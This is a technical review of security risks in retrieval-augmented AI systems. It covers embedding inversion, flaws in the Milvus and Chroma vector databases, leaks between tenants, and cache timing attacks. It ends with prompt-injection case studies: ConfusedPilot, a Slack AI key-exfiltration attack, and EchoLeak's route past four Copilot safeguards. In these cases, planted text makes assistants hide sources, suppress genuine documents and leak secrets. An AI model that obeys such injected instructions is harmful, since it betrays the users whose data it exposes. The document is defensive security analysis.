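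Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, keep one vector per document and pass it through a trained 24-layer network before storage. The training minimises three quantities together:

L = ℓ_task + αI_global + βI_local

The first term is the error on a task such as matching similar questions. I_global estimates the mutual information between the text and the protected vector, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. I_local does the same for keywords and their antonyms, so that "hot" and "cold" stay distinguishable. The weights α and β set the balance among the terms.

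The reported results are far better than SHAQ's. For embeddings from the T5 model, the attack's token F1 fell from 94–98% to 4–5%, while accuracy at matching questions fell from 96.9% to 96.7%. Two methods based on differential privacy cut that accuracy to about 50%. The defence made training take up to 3.4 times as long per batch.

An F1 score of 4% is suspiciously low. An attacker who ignored the vector and wrote common English words might well score higher, so the result may reflect the decoder's failure on unfamiliar input more than a lack of information in the vector. Liu and colleagues used decoders that write the text in one pass, first GPT-2 and then larger models, and did not try Vec2Text's loop of guessing and correcting. The protected vectors still match similar questions almost perfectly, so an attacker able to run the protective network could test guesses against them. Both protection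 and accuracy dropped when the network was used with an embedding model it had not been trained on.

Eguard needs a tenth of SHAQ's storage but must process every query as well as every document. The two papers used different attacks, texts and measures, so their scores don't show which method protects better. SHAQ's protection is easier to predict, because an owner can read the shadow queries and see what a thief would get.

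### Searching encrypted vectors

Stronger encryption is possible if the server can compute on data without reading it. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a server multiply encrypted numbers and return an encrypted similarity score that only the owner can decrypt, but it is much slower than ordinary arithmetic. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) describes an encryption method that needs less computation and lets a single server determine exactly which of two stored vectors is nearer to a query. The method still reveals to the server the outcome of each comparison, and therefore which items answer which queries.

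*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) encrypts the stored embeddings so that they look uniformly random. Converting the encrypted data to vectors and decoding them with a language model produced grammatical sentences unrelated to the original text. Random vectors also produced readable sentences, so fluent output alone is not evidence that an attack has worked.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) says that no deployed system yet encrypts embeddings at the level of queries. This claim is too strong if it includes products such as Cloaked AI, whose encryption preserves distances between vectors, but it seems fair for encryption that also hides those distances. The paper also notes that one academic alternative, which splits the index between two servers that must not collude, has not been tested for speed or recall in realistic conditions.

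### Encryption at rest

Most database vendors that advertise encryption mean encryption at rest, in which the system encrypts data when writing it to disk. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* cites Weaviate, which recommends encrypting the disk volume, and Milvus, which protects data on disk and in transit. Encryption at rest prevents someone who steals a drive or a copy of the encrypted files from reading the data without the key. But the running database has to decrypt the data to use it, so it holds readable vectors in memory and returns them through its normal interface. An intruder with a working login can get the same vectors as a legitimate user, and so can a hosting company's administrator who can read the server's memory.

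Disk encryption also doesn't remove vectors that the database fails to delete. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 of 5,000 records from a Chroma database. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file. In a separate test on deleted biographies of 98 living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the names.

One proposed defense is to encrypt a deleted vector and then destroy its key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced recovery to zero. However, an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a small database that Chroma uses, can leave the key readable on disk. A backup made before the deletion also still contains the original vector.

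## Milvus and Chroma: database servers open to strangers

Anyone who can freely query a running database can read its contents, even if the disk is strongly encrypted. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides what that person may read or change.

Milvus and Chroma are open-source vector databases that companies can run on their own servers. Between November 2025 and May 2026, researchers made public three flaws that let strangers bypass authentication, two in Milvus and one in Chroma. Scans of the internet had already found hundreds of vector databases that didn't require a login.

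### Two flaws in Milvus

The first flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-64513, was in the Milvus proxy, which receives requests and passes them to the rest of the system. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker without a login could bypass every authentication check in the proxy and gain full administrative access. The attacker could then read, change or delete data and manage the databases.

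A team at the Chinese technology company ByteDance found the flaw and reported it to Milvus's maintainers, who thank the team in an advisory reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-mhjq-8c7m-3f7p* (2025). Owners who couldn't upgrade at once could set up a gateway in front of the database to remove one particular header, a labelled field sent with a web request. This workaround suggests that Milvus's proxy trusted information that any sender could write.

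The second flaw, CVE-2026-26190, became public in February 2026. It concerned port 9091, a numbered network channel that Milvus uses for management and opened by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-26190 Detail*, the US government's record, describes two problems with it:

- Milvus offered its full web interface on this port without any authentication, including the functions for changing data and managing login credentials.
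- A debugging function on the same port did require a token, but the default token was predictable. Anyone who had it could make the server evaluate expressions of their choice.

According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-26190*, Milvus's management port skipped authentication even when the owner required a login on the main ports. An owner could test a wrong password, see Milvus reject it, and reasonably conclude that the database was secure. Wiz credits one researcher with the discovery and two others with independent reports, so the flaw was probably not hard to find.

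The table combines INCIBE's record of the first flaw with GitLab's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026). The two severity scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so the small gap between them means little.

| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Affected versions | Fixed versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-64513 | 9.3 | Before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 in their respective series | 2.4.24, 2.5.21, 2.6.5 |
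| CVE-2026-26190 | 9.8 | All before 2.5.27, and 2.6.0 to 2.6.9 | 2.5.27, 2.6.10 |

All three versions that fixed the November flaw still had the February one, so owners who upgraded promptly in November had to upgrade again three months later. The 2.4 series has no release that fixes the February flaw, so its users had to move to a newer series. Even after the February fix, according to Wiz, the management port requires a login only if the owner has turned on authentication.

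Wiz found no evidence that attackers had used the February flaw, and cited a forecast of about a 0.3% chance of exploitation in the near term. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder who reads a database through its normal interface looks much like an ordinary user, and the owner may never notice.

### A flaw in Chroma without a fix

The Chroma flaw, CVE-2026-45829, is more serious because it lets a stranger run code on the server. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) explains how it arose. Tonglet works at HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems.

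Chroma can compute embeddings itself. A request to create a collection (a named group of documents) can specify an embedding model for the server to download from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can share models. Some models come with their own code, and the request can include a setting that makes the server run it. Chroma's Python server accepted both the model and the setting without restriction.

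The server also loaded the model before checking the login, so a stranger's code had already run by the time the server rejected the request. That code could reach everything the server process could, including the stored data and any passwords or keys for other services.

Either mistake would be a problem on its own. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) records a related flaw that lets a logged-in user with permission to update a collection run code in the same way. Moving the login check to the start would keep strangers out but would not fix this second flaw. Tonglet recommends both moving the check and removing the dangerous settings from requests.

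GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) rates the flaw 10, the maximum severity, and lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected. In June, it reported that no solution was available. Hadrian, another security company, also found version 1.5.9 unpatched. In September, OSV's record of the related flaw still listed 1.5.9 as the last affected version and listed no fixed version.

HiddenLayer says it tried to reach Chroma four times between February and April 2026, by email, through an industry group and on social media, and got no reply. According to SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover*, an independent researcher says they reported the flaw in November 2025 and also got no reply. If so, Chroma had about six months' warning before the details became public.

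Owners can avoid the flaw without waiting for a fix. Tonglet advises using Chroma's other server, which is written in Rust and doesn't run the faulty code, or letting only trusted computers connect to the Python server.

Because Chroma has two servers, one in Python and one in Rust, it is also hard to say how many installations are at risk. HiddenLayer found that 73% of the Chroma servers it located on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later. SecurityWeek reported this as the share of servers affected, but the version number doesn't show whether an installation uses Python or Rust. The ready-made packages on Docker Hub, a common source of server software, have used Rust since 1.0.0, so the vulnerable share is probably well below 73%.

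Sources disagree about whether attackers have used the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683 · Chromadb · Chromadb* says attackers are actively exploiting it, but describes no attacks. HOL's *CVE-2026-45829*, which draws on data from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, does not mark it as known to be exploited. Some attackers have probably tried, given how long the flaw has been public without a fix, but there is little evidence that any have succeeded.

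The Rust server has a separate authorization flaw. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that a logged-in user who knows a collection's identifier can read, change or delete its contents, even if the collection belongs to another tenant. The server looks up the collection by its identifier without checking who owns it. These identifiers are long and normally random, so an attacker is unlikely to guess one and would have to obtain it, perhaps from a log file or a former colleague.

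The Python server has a similar gap. Its older interface never passes the request's tenant to the authorization check, and owners can't switch that interface off, according to HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026). Attackers must already be logged in to exploit this flaw, so it gives strangers no access, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*. Owners who move from Python to Rust therefore shut out strangers but still can't rely on Chroma to keep their own users out of each other's data.

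### Counting open servers

Software flaws matter less on servers that don't require a login. Several security companies have looked for such servers using search engines that list computers reachable from the internet. The companies typically search for a particular database product, then check whether each server returns data without a password.

Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* describes an early search of this kind (covered in BetaNews' *Publicly available GenAI development apps open to exploitation*, August 2024). The search found about 30 servers with corporate or private data, including company emails, financial records, customers' personal details and job applicants' résumés. Legit Security doesn't say how many servers it checked, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is. Most of the owners the company contacted then blocked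 access.

Trend Micro reported in November 2024 that it had found around 240 Chroma servers running without authentication and only around 40 that required it. For Weaviate, another open-source vector database, it found just over 70 servers without authentication and just over 40 that required it.

UpGuard (2025) located 1,170 Chroma servers in April 2025. It requested a list of collections from each server and then their contents, and 406 (35%) returned some data. The other 764 either required a login or had no data, so UpGuard counted empty servers that let anyone in as not exposed. Its summary that about a third allow anonymous access is therefore an underestimate, and the 35% does not show an improvement on Trend Micro's figures, in which about 85% of Chroma servers were open.

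Positive Technologies more recently reported over 4,500 Chroma servers, but doesn't say how many are open. The rise from a few hundred in 2024 probably reflects some real growth, but it can't be used to calculate a growth rate because the companies used different search tools and may have identified servers differently.

Most of the 406 stores in UpGuard's scan had little worth stealing. Their owners seemed to be experimenting, though 32% of the stores had five or more collections and one had 4,315. Many of the working databases supplied chatbots with facts that a business would make public, such as the amenities of holiday flats in India. One held logs of customer support chats.

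The most notable exposed database belonged to My Jedai, a Russian AI startup. UpGuard's *Shadow AI leak exposes data from 571 Canva Creators* (2025) reports that one of the database's 341 collections held survey responses from people who make designs for the graphics company Canva, with their email addresses and countries of residence. The leak did not require a failure in Canva's own systems, because the data was in another company's database.

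Orca Security later searched across several products and reports worse leaks, including medical records with diagnoses, facial recognition data and cloud access keys. One open database contained a company's support tickets, in which customers had written their passwords. Orca's researchers used some of these passwords to log in to customers' accounts on other platforms. Orca doesn't say how many servers it examined or how many were open, so its examples don't show how common such leaks are.

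Default settings explain much of the exposure. UpGuard quotes Chroma's documentation as saying that the software does not require authentication unless the owner turns it on. Orca makes the same point about vector databases generally, and adds that many people who install them know more about machine learning than about securing servers. UpGuard notes that Elasticsearch, an older search database, also once shipped without authentication, and that its developers changed this after frequent leaks.

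### What is different about a vector database

The two Milvus flaws have little to do with vectors. GitLab classifies the February flaw as missing authentication, an insecure default and an exposed dangerous function, all of which can occur in any kind of database. The Chroma flaw is partly specific to vector databases, since an ordinary database has no reason to download a neural network at a user's request. Keeping the database off the public internet and installing updates would have helped most in these cases. OWASP's entry on vector weaknesses recommends fine-grained permissions but neither of these simpler measures.

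An intruder who gets into an open vector database usually has no need for embedding inversion, because the database stores whole passages of text beside the vectors. Passages from emails and support tickets contain secrets that nobody would deliberately put in a table of customer records. Similarity search also makes these secrets easier to find, because an intruder can search for passages about passwords without knowing how the owner organised the data or what words the passages use.

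Most of the open servers in these scans would probably have accepted changes too. Legit Security reports that an attacker could have altered several databases, including one with patients' information behind a medical chatbot. In a demonstration, UpGuard added misleading documents, deleted correct ones and replaced others with text that sent users to an attacker's website. A language model uses whatever the search returns as knowledge, so such changes may alter its answers even if nobody has touched the model.

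An intruder with this access has a much easier task than someone who can only upload a document. An uploaded document has to compete with the genuine one, but the intruder can delete the genuine one. If the database accepts vectors directly, the intruder can also give any text the same vector as an expected question, and that text will rank first in the search results whatever it is about.

Legit Security notes that an intruder could also change only the vectors and leave the readable text as it is, which would be extremely hard to spot. In the earlier example, chunk A scores 0.96 for the question about hotel prices. If an intruder changes its vector to (0, 0, 1), its score falls to 0 and chunk B comes first, but the text in chunk A's record is unchanged.

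An owner could detect this by embedding the stored text again and comparing the results with the stored vectors, which would take little computation even for millions of passages. This check would not catch an intruder who had rewritten the text and computed a matching vector for it. To detect that, the owner would have to compare the stored text with the original documents, which is impossible for a company that has kept only the database.

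None of the four companies that looked inside open servers reports finding data that an attacker had altered. An outsider would have trouble spotting such changes, because a false opening time or repayment rule looks no different from a true one.

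## Search indexes shared by several customers

A vector database that blocks unauthorized users can still expose one customer's documents to another. A firm that sells a support chatbot to 500 businesses may well run one system for all of them, and it must ensure that a question from one business never retrieves another's contracts.

### Three ways to separate tenants

The firm can give each tenant a separate database, give each one a compartment (called a collection or namespace by vendors) in a shared database, or store all tenants' chunks together and filter every search by owner. The tenant limits in the table come from Zilliz's *Implement Multi-tenancy*, a guide to a hosted service based on Milvus. Other products have different limits.

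| Design | Most tenants | Main cost | Mistake that exposes data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A database per tenant | 1,024 | Disk space, processing threads and backups for each tenant | Connecting to the wrong database |
| A collection or namespace per tenant | 16,384 | Overhead for each collection | Naming the wrong collection |
| One shared collection with a filter | Millions | A search may have to scan everyone's data | Leaving out the filter or giving it the wrong value |

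Separate databases isolate tenants well, but the application must select the right one. In SingleStore's *Designing for Multi-Tenant Applications*, a "USE" command sets the database for the queries that follow. A program that failed to switch between two customers would run the second customer's search on the first one's data. Stolen passwords are another risk. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports a test of a design with separate logins for each tenant's vector database, in which 2 of 35 attacks on the logins succeeded. That rate probably depends mostly on how strong the passwords were.

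Vendors disagree about the other two designs. Pinecone's *Data modeling* recommends a namespace per tenant. In its example of 100 tenants with 1 GB of data each, searching one tenant's namespace costs 1 read unit, Pinecone's billing unit, while a filtered search of a single shared namespace costs 100 because the database scans all 100 GB. Qdrant's *Configure Multitenancy* recommends one collection for all tenants in most cases, and Qdrant's cloud service allows only 1,000 collections per cluster by default.

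MongoDB also recommends a single collection, with a tenant's identifier on every record. It argues that separate collections in the same database add no isolation, and that separate databases have no meaningful security advantage for most uses. This may be true against an intruder who has broken into the server, but separating tenants can also limit the damage from programming mistakes. A developer who forgets to filter by tenant in a shared collection exposes every tenant's data. In Pinecone, every read or write targets a single namespace, and a query that doesn't name one goes to a default namespace, which is empty if every tenant has its own. The chatbot would find nothing, so someone would notice the mistake quickly.

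Weaviate's *Multi-tenancy operations* describes a feature that stores each tenant's data in a separate part of the index, but developers have to turn it on.

### Filtering before and after the search

Suppose that chunk A in the toy store belongs to tenant 1, while B and C belong to tenant 2. Tenant 2 asks the question about hotel prices, and the system returns only the best match (k = 1):

- Without a filter, the search returns A, which scores 0.96. Tenant 2 sees tenant 1's text.
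- If the system filters after the search, the search picks A and the filter removes it. Tenant 2 gets nothing, even though it owns a relevant chunk.
- If the system filters before the search, it compares only B and C with the question and returns B, which scores 0.48.

Systems that filter after the search usually fetch more candidates than they need. With two candidates, the toy search would find A and B, remove A and return B.

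Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested filtering on 300 synthetic documents from three tenants, covering finance, engineering and law. They sent 300 questions about documents that the person asking had no right to see. Filtering reduced the share of questions that retrieved at least one forbidden chunk from 98–100% to zero.

Neither result is surprising, since the questions asked for the forbidden documents and a working filter should remove them all. The test assumes every chunk is labeled with the right owner, so it can't measure how often real systems mislabel chunks. Another 90 questions contained malicious instructions, such as a request to ignore the rules. These also failed to get past the filter, which runs before the language model receives any text.

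Arceo and Narsing recommend filtering on the server. In the experiment, filtering worked just as well when the customer's own software requested it, but a customer could alter that software to skip the step. Their server-side version added about 19 milliseconds to each search, mostly for checking the user's identity, while the language model took several seconds to answer.

They also measured how filtering after the search affects recall, which here means the share of the five best permitted chunks that the system finds. The system fetched 25 candidates, five times as many as it needed. Recall was 1.000 with 100 chunks, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. These figures are exactly 100 divided by the number of chunks, which is too regular for ordinary documents and probably reflects how the test data was built. If three tenants had equal shares of a well-mixed store,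 25 candidates would include about eight permitted chunks, whatever the store's size. But filtering would still severely reduce recall for a small tenant in a large store, because nearly all the candidates would belong to other tenants.

### Why approximate indexes make this harder

An exact search can filter first, skipping every chunk that belongs to another tenant. An HNSW index is harder to filter because it links chunks of different tenants. If the search ignores other tenants' chunks, it also loses the links through them and may never reach some relevant chunks. If it follows those links and filters afterwards, it needs a long list of candidates.

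Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HONEYBEE*, estimate that a search must retrieve about k/s candidates to find k chunks the user may read, where s is the share of all chunks open to that user. In one of their tests, the average user could read 3.6% of the documents, so finding ten results would take about 280 candidates. The estimate assumes that permitted chunks are spread evenly, so a question about a topic that mainly concerns other users would need more.

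One remedy is to add links to the index's graph so that a filtered search can still move through it. Another is exact search, which doesn't use a graph. MongoDB recommends it for tenants with fewer than 10,000 documents each, which fits Lin's finding that HNSW is no faster than exact search below 100,000.

HoneyBee, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, divides the store into overlapping indexes based on roles, which are groups of users with the same permissions, such as "HR" or "manager". It starts with one index for everybody, then repeatedly splits the largest index by moving roles into a new one. At each step it picks the role whose move should save the most search time per unit of extra memory. Documents that several roles can read may have to be copied into more than one index, so the splitting stops at a memory limit the owner sets.

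Zhong and colleagues compared HoneyBee with a single shared index that filters after the search, using 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. When permissions followed a company hierarchy, HoneyBee answered six times as fast and used 1.4 times the memory. A separate index for every role was about as fast but used 3.5 times the memory. For searches that return 100 results instead of ten, HoneyBee was at best 13.5 times as fast, with 1.24 times the memory. When permissions were random, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the memory.

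These tests concern staff of one organisation, who share many documents. Separate customers usually share none, so an index per tenant would create little duplication for HoneyBee to reduce. HoneyBee also still filters results within each index, so a missing filter would expose some documents, though fewer than in a single shared index.

### Words revealed by relevance scores

A correct filter stops tenants from reading each other's documents, but it may not stop them from learning what the documents contain. *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated such leaks on three commercial services. The paper studied keyword search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, rather than vector search.

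Keyword search engines give rare words more weight than common ones. In the basic formula, the score of document d for a word t is:

score(t, d) = tf × (1 + log(N / (df + 1)))

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents in the index, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. In a shared index, N and df usually count every tenant's documents. The filter removes other tenants' documents from the results, but those documents still affect the scores of the ones that remain.

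Suppose an attacker wants to know whether another tenant's documents mention "Bluefinch", a secret project. The attacker uploads a document containing that word and a long random string, then searches for each. In an index of 1,000 documents, the random string appears only in the attacker's document, so df is 1 and the score is 7.21 (using natural logarithms). If one other document mentions Bluefinch, df is 2 and the score is 6.81. The attacker can tell from the lower score that the word is in someone else's document.

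Büttcher and Clarke described this leak in 2005 for search on a shared computer. Exploiting it in a large online service is harder, because scores fluctuate as other customers add files and the exact formula is secret. An attacker can compare the scores of two words in the same document without knowing the formula, and can repeat the measurements to learn how large a difference must be to stand out from the fluctuation.

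Large services also split their index into shards, each with its own word counts, and the attacker can't choose where a document goes. Wang and colleagues solved this by writing the same random string into two of their own documents. If the string's score dropped, the documents were on the same shard. They repeated this with new documents until they had one on every shard they could find.

| Service | Shards found | Average error when counting documents with a word | Attack without scores |
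| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub (software code) | 191, in 104 hours | About 2, for counts up to 999 | Worked |
| Orchestrate.io (databases for apps) | 50, in 12 hours | Under 6, for counts up to 499 | Failed |
| Xen.do (search across a user's accounts) | 4 | Mostly 0 or 1, in a small test | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues also hid 50 random words in a simulated victim's document on GitHub and Orchestrate.io, then tested for those words and 50 others. Over 50 rounds on GitHub, the attack identified every hidden word with no false positives. They used only their own accounts as victims and avoided looking for real secrets, so the results show that the leak existed on live services but not that anyone lost data through it.

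The attack can only confirm guesses, and it works best on strings that are rare but guessable. Nearly every string of four or five characters already appeared somewhere on GitHub, so finding one revealed nothing. For strings of nine or more characters, the false alarm rate fell below 0.5%.

A credit card number fits these conditions. If an attacker knows the first six and last four digits, a million possibilities remain, and the check digit rules out nine in ten of them. At GitHub's limit of 5,000 requests an hour, one account could test the remaining 100,000 on one shard in 20 hours. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the attack would take under a day, but they count all million possibilities, which would take more than eight days at that rate.

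Filtering before the search doesn't necessarily help. In a local test of Elasticsearch, the search software behind GitHub and Orchestrate.io, adding a tenant filter to the query did not stop the leak, because the word counts still covered the whole index. Hiding the scores is not enough either. On GitHub's website, which showed only the order of results, the attacker could search for both words together and see which of two documents came first. This method failed on Orchestrate.io because its scoring formula also depended on the order of the words in the query.

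A separate index for each tenant removes the leak, but Wang and colleagues considered this too expensive for the largest services. They proposed taking the word counts from public documents instead. Counts for all of English Wikipedia would need about 250 MB, and the change slowed searches by about 1%.

### What carries over to vector search

The word-count leak does not affect pure vector search, because a chunk's cosine score doesn't depend on what other tenants have stored. But many RAG systems use hybrid search, which combines vectors with keyword scores. The keyword formula is usually BM25, which also gives rare words more weight, and Wang and colleagues expected their attacks to extend to it. A hybrid system is therefore probably vulnerable if it counts words across all tenants. Developers should ask their vendor whether tenants share word counts, since a tenant filter alone doesn't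 guarantee separate counts.

Vector search could also leak information if the system filters out other tenants' chunks only after searching. In the toy example, tenant 2 knows its own chunks, so it can calculate that B should score 0.48. When the search returns nothing, tenant 2 can infer that someone else has a chunk that scores higher. An attacker could use this to test a guess about another tenant's documents. They would upload a sentence close to the guess, search for the guess itself, and check whether the uploaded sentence is missing from the results.

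This would be an example of the inference between tenants that OWASP's 2026 entry covers, but it is hypothetical, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Arceo and Narsing tested it. Fetching extra candidates would make it harder, and filtering before the search should prevent it. Searching until there are enough permitted results would also hide the gap, but might take longer when other tenants' chunks are in the way, and that delay could reveal the same thing.

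*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes another possible attack, in which a tenant crafts a query whose vector lies close to another tenant's data. The attack works only if the filter that separates tenants is missing or faulty, and then an ordinary question can also retrieve the data, as Arceo and Narsing's experiment showed.

The company that hosts the database can learn more than a tenant can. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) considers a host that stores encrypted vectors and can't read the queries, but can recognise when the same record appears in several results. Records that often appear together are probably about similar subjects, so the host can gradually map how the documents are related without seeing any similarity scores.

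### Shared caches in the language model

Separating customers in the vector store doesn't protect a chunk after the system has pasted it into a prompt. Services that run language models often keep a prompt's intermediate calculations in memory, in a KV cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses the calculations and starts answering sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and time the response. A fast start suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

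*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) simulates a delay of 5 milliseconds for cached text and 50 for uncached text, though real delays vary more. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites two attacks, PromptPeek and InputSnatch, that reconstructed users' prompts from such timings without access to the server's internals. Unlike the missing-result attack on vector search, these attacks have been demonstrated, but they target the model's cache, not the database.

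Other customers' traffic could also make the timings less reliable. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies this effect using only test prompts and does not try to recover any real user's text.

In a RAG system, the cached text can include private chunks. An attacker would have to guess both the chunk and everything before it in the prompt, which is easier if the attacker knows the developer's instructions and the chunk comes straight after them. Arceo and Narsing recommend that tenants share one language model to save money, and explicitly exclude timing and cache attacks from their security guarantee. A firm that follows their design can prevent this attack by keeping a separate cache for each tenant, but answers will be slower when several tenants send the same text.

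## Workplace assistants: ConfusedPilot, Slack AI and EchoLeak

A company can keep its search index apart from other companies' indexes, but its own assistant still has to search text from many authors. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI are useful because they can read almost everything the user can read, including messages from colleagues and strangers. Someone who can add text to that collection but can't read the rest of it may be able to use the assistant to obtain the rest.

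Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, a name from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a reporting program is allowed to write to any file on a computer and lets users choose where to save their reports. A user who isn't allowed to change the payroll file can name it as the destination, and the program will overwrite it.

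When an employee asks a RAG assistant a question, the software might retrieve one chunk from a confidential plan and another from a stranger's email, and paste both into the prompt beside the question. The language model receives everything as one run of text and cannot reliably distinguish the user's commands from material it should only read. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them and use the plan, which the stranger could not open. Because retrieval delivers the instructions, this form of indirect prompt injection works even if the employee never opens the email.

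### ConfusedPilot: one shared file

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested what a dishonest employee could do to Copilot for Microsoft 365. The attacker only had to save a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and share it with the victim, and needed no access to the victim's other documents.

The paper's running example is a fictional clothing company. Alice, a sales manager, writes a report saying fleece jacket sales are up in every region. Eve, who works under her, shares a fake report saying they are down. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

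False figures alone did not fool Copilot. It presented both reports with links, so Bob would have noticed the contradiction. Eve then added short statements aimed at the assistant, which had three effects:

- When her report claimed priority over all others, Copilot left out Alice's.
- When it asked not to be cited, for privacy reasons, Copilot dropped the link that would have led Bob to Eve.
- When it was labelled confidential, Copilot refused to answer at all, although Bob had every right to read Alice's report.

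RoyChowdhury and colleagues filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, a public set of questions and answers. They planted malicious files among 100 to 500 genuine ones on the same topic, asked the same question repeatedly, and timed how long the answer took to change. With one malicious file among 100 genuine ones, Copilot began to ignore the genuine documents after 74 seconds. With five among 500, it took 336 seconds. All three effects appeared within 12 minutes in every test.

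Most of the delay is probably the time Copilot takes to index new files. However, the delay rose from 336 seconds to 587 when the attacker could read only half of the 500 genuine documents. An attacker's reading rights shouldn't affect how quickly Copilot indexes their file, and the paper doesn't explain the increase.

The paper also doesn't report the attacks' success rate. In its sample conversation, Copilot's answer combines a 65% fall from Eve's report with revenue of $11.1 million from Alice's, although Eve had written $1.1 million. Either Copilot merged the two reports or someone made a copying error. The experiment is still good evidence that a shared file could change the answers Copilot gave a colleague in 2024.

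### After the file is gone

Copilot searches an index that it updates at intervals, so its answers can still include text that someone has deleted from the files. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long deleted text kept appearing.

| Change to the files | Time until answers stopped using the text |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker deletes the fake report | 42 seconds |
| Attacker edits the false text out of the report | 74 seconds |
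| Owner deletes a genuine document | 164 seconds |
| Owner edits text out of a genuine document | 183 seconds |

After Eve deletes her report, Copilot can still repeat its contents and cite it with a dead link. This would be hard to use as an attack, since Bob would have to ask his question within 42 seconds. The danger lasts longer if Bob saves the answer in his own document, because Copilot can then retrieve the false figures from that file long after Eve has deleted hers. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this spread but do not measure how far it goes.

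Permissions can be out of date in the same way. In one of the paper's scenarios, an owner shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access before anyone opens it. If Copilot has indexed the file in the meantime, it might still reveal the contents. The reported times are for deleted text, so they are only a rough guide to how long this risk would last after access is withdrawn.

### Slack AI: a message in an empty channel

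Slack AI answers questions using messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which describes an attack that stole data from private channels. The attacker needed an account in the same company's Slack workspace but no access to those channels.

The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted one message there. Slack AI searches every public channel in a workspace, including ones the user hasn't joined, and the user's private channels. In the demonstration, the victim had stored an API key (a password that lets a program use an online service) in a private channel. The attacker's message named the same key. When the victim asked for the key, Slack AI found both messages and put them in one prompt.

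Slack AI followed the planted instructions and answered with a false error message and a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker's server. The answer cited only the victim's private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor says an attacker could steal anything in a private channel without knowing what was there. Its demonstration is narrower, because the attacker already knew which service the API key was for. The search also returned other messages about API keys, which makes the broader claim plausible.

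An outsider without an account might also have been able to plant instructions. On August 14, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to search uploaded files and connected drives. An employee could then upload a PDF from the internet without noticing instructions hidden in its text. PromptArmor thought this attack would very likely work, but had finished testing before the change.

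Slack replied on August 19 that the evidence was insufficient, and that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which every member can search by design. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key was in a private one, and Slack did not address how the message could expose the key to the attacker. Slack later patched the flaw, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024). PromptArmor describes only a demonstration and reports no victims.

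### EchoLeak: an email from anyone

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. The victim didn't have to open the message or click on anything. Aim Labs, the research team of an AI security company, found the flaw in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

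The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email without knowing what the employee would ask. Aim Labs wrote one long email with sections on common office subjects, such as training new staff and taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each. If the software cut the email into chunks, each section would have its own vector, and the email would match many questions. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether it searched by vector. Copilot still retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

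Aim Labs then had to get past four of Microsoft's safeguards:

- A classifier scanned incoming text for planted instructions. It missed an email that seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The browser loaded images only from approved sites. The attack put the stolen data in an image address and sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passed it to the attacker's server. Browsers load images automatically, so this needed no click.
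- Copilot normally cites its sources. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

The attack could take anything in the model's prompt, but not everything the employee could read. The prompt included the conversation so far, any emails and files that Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker's instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information available.

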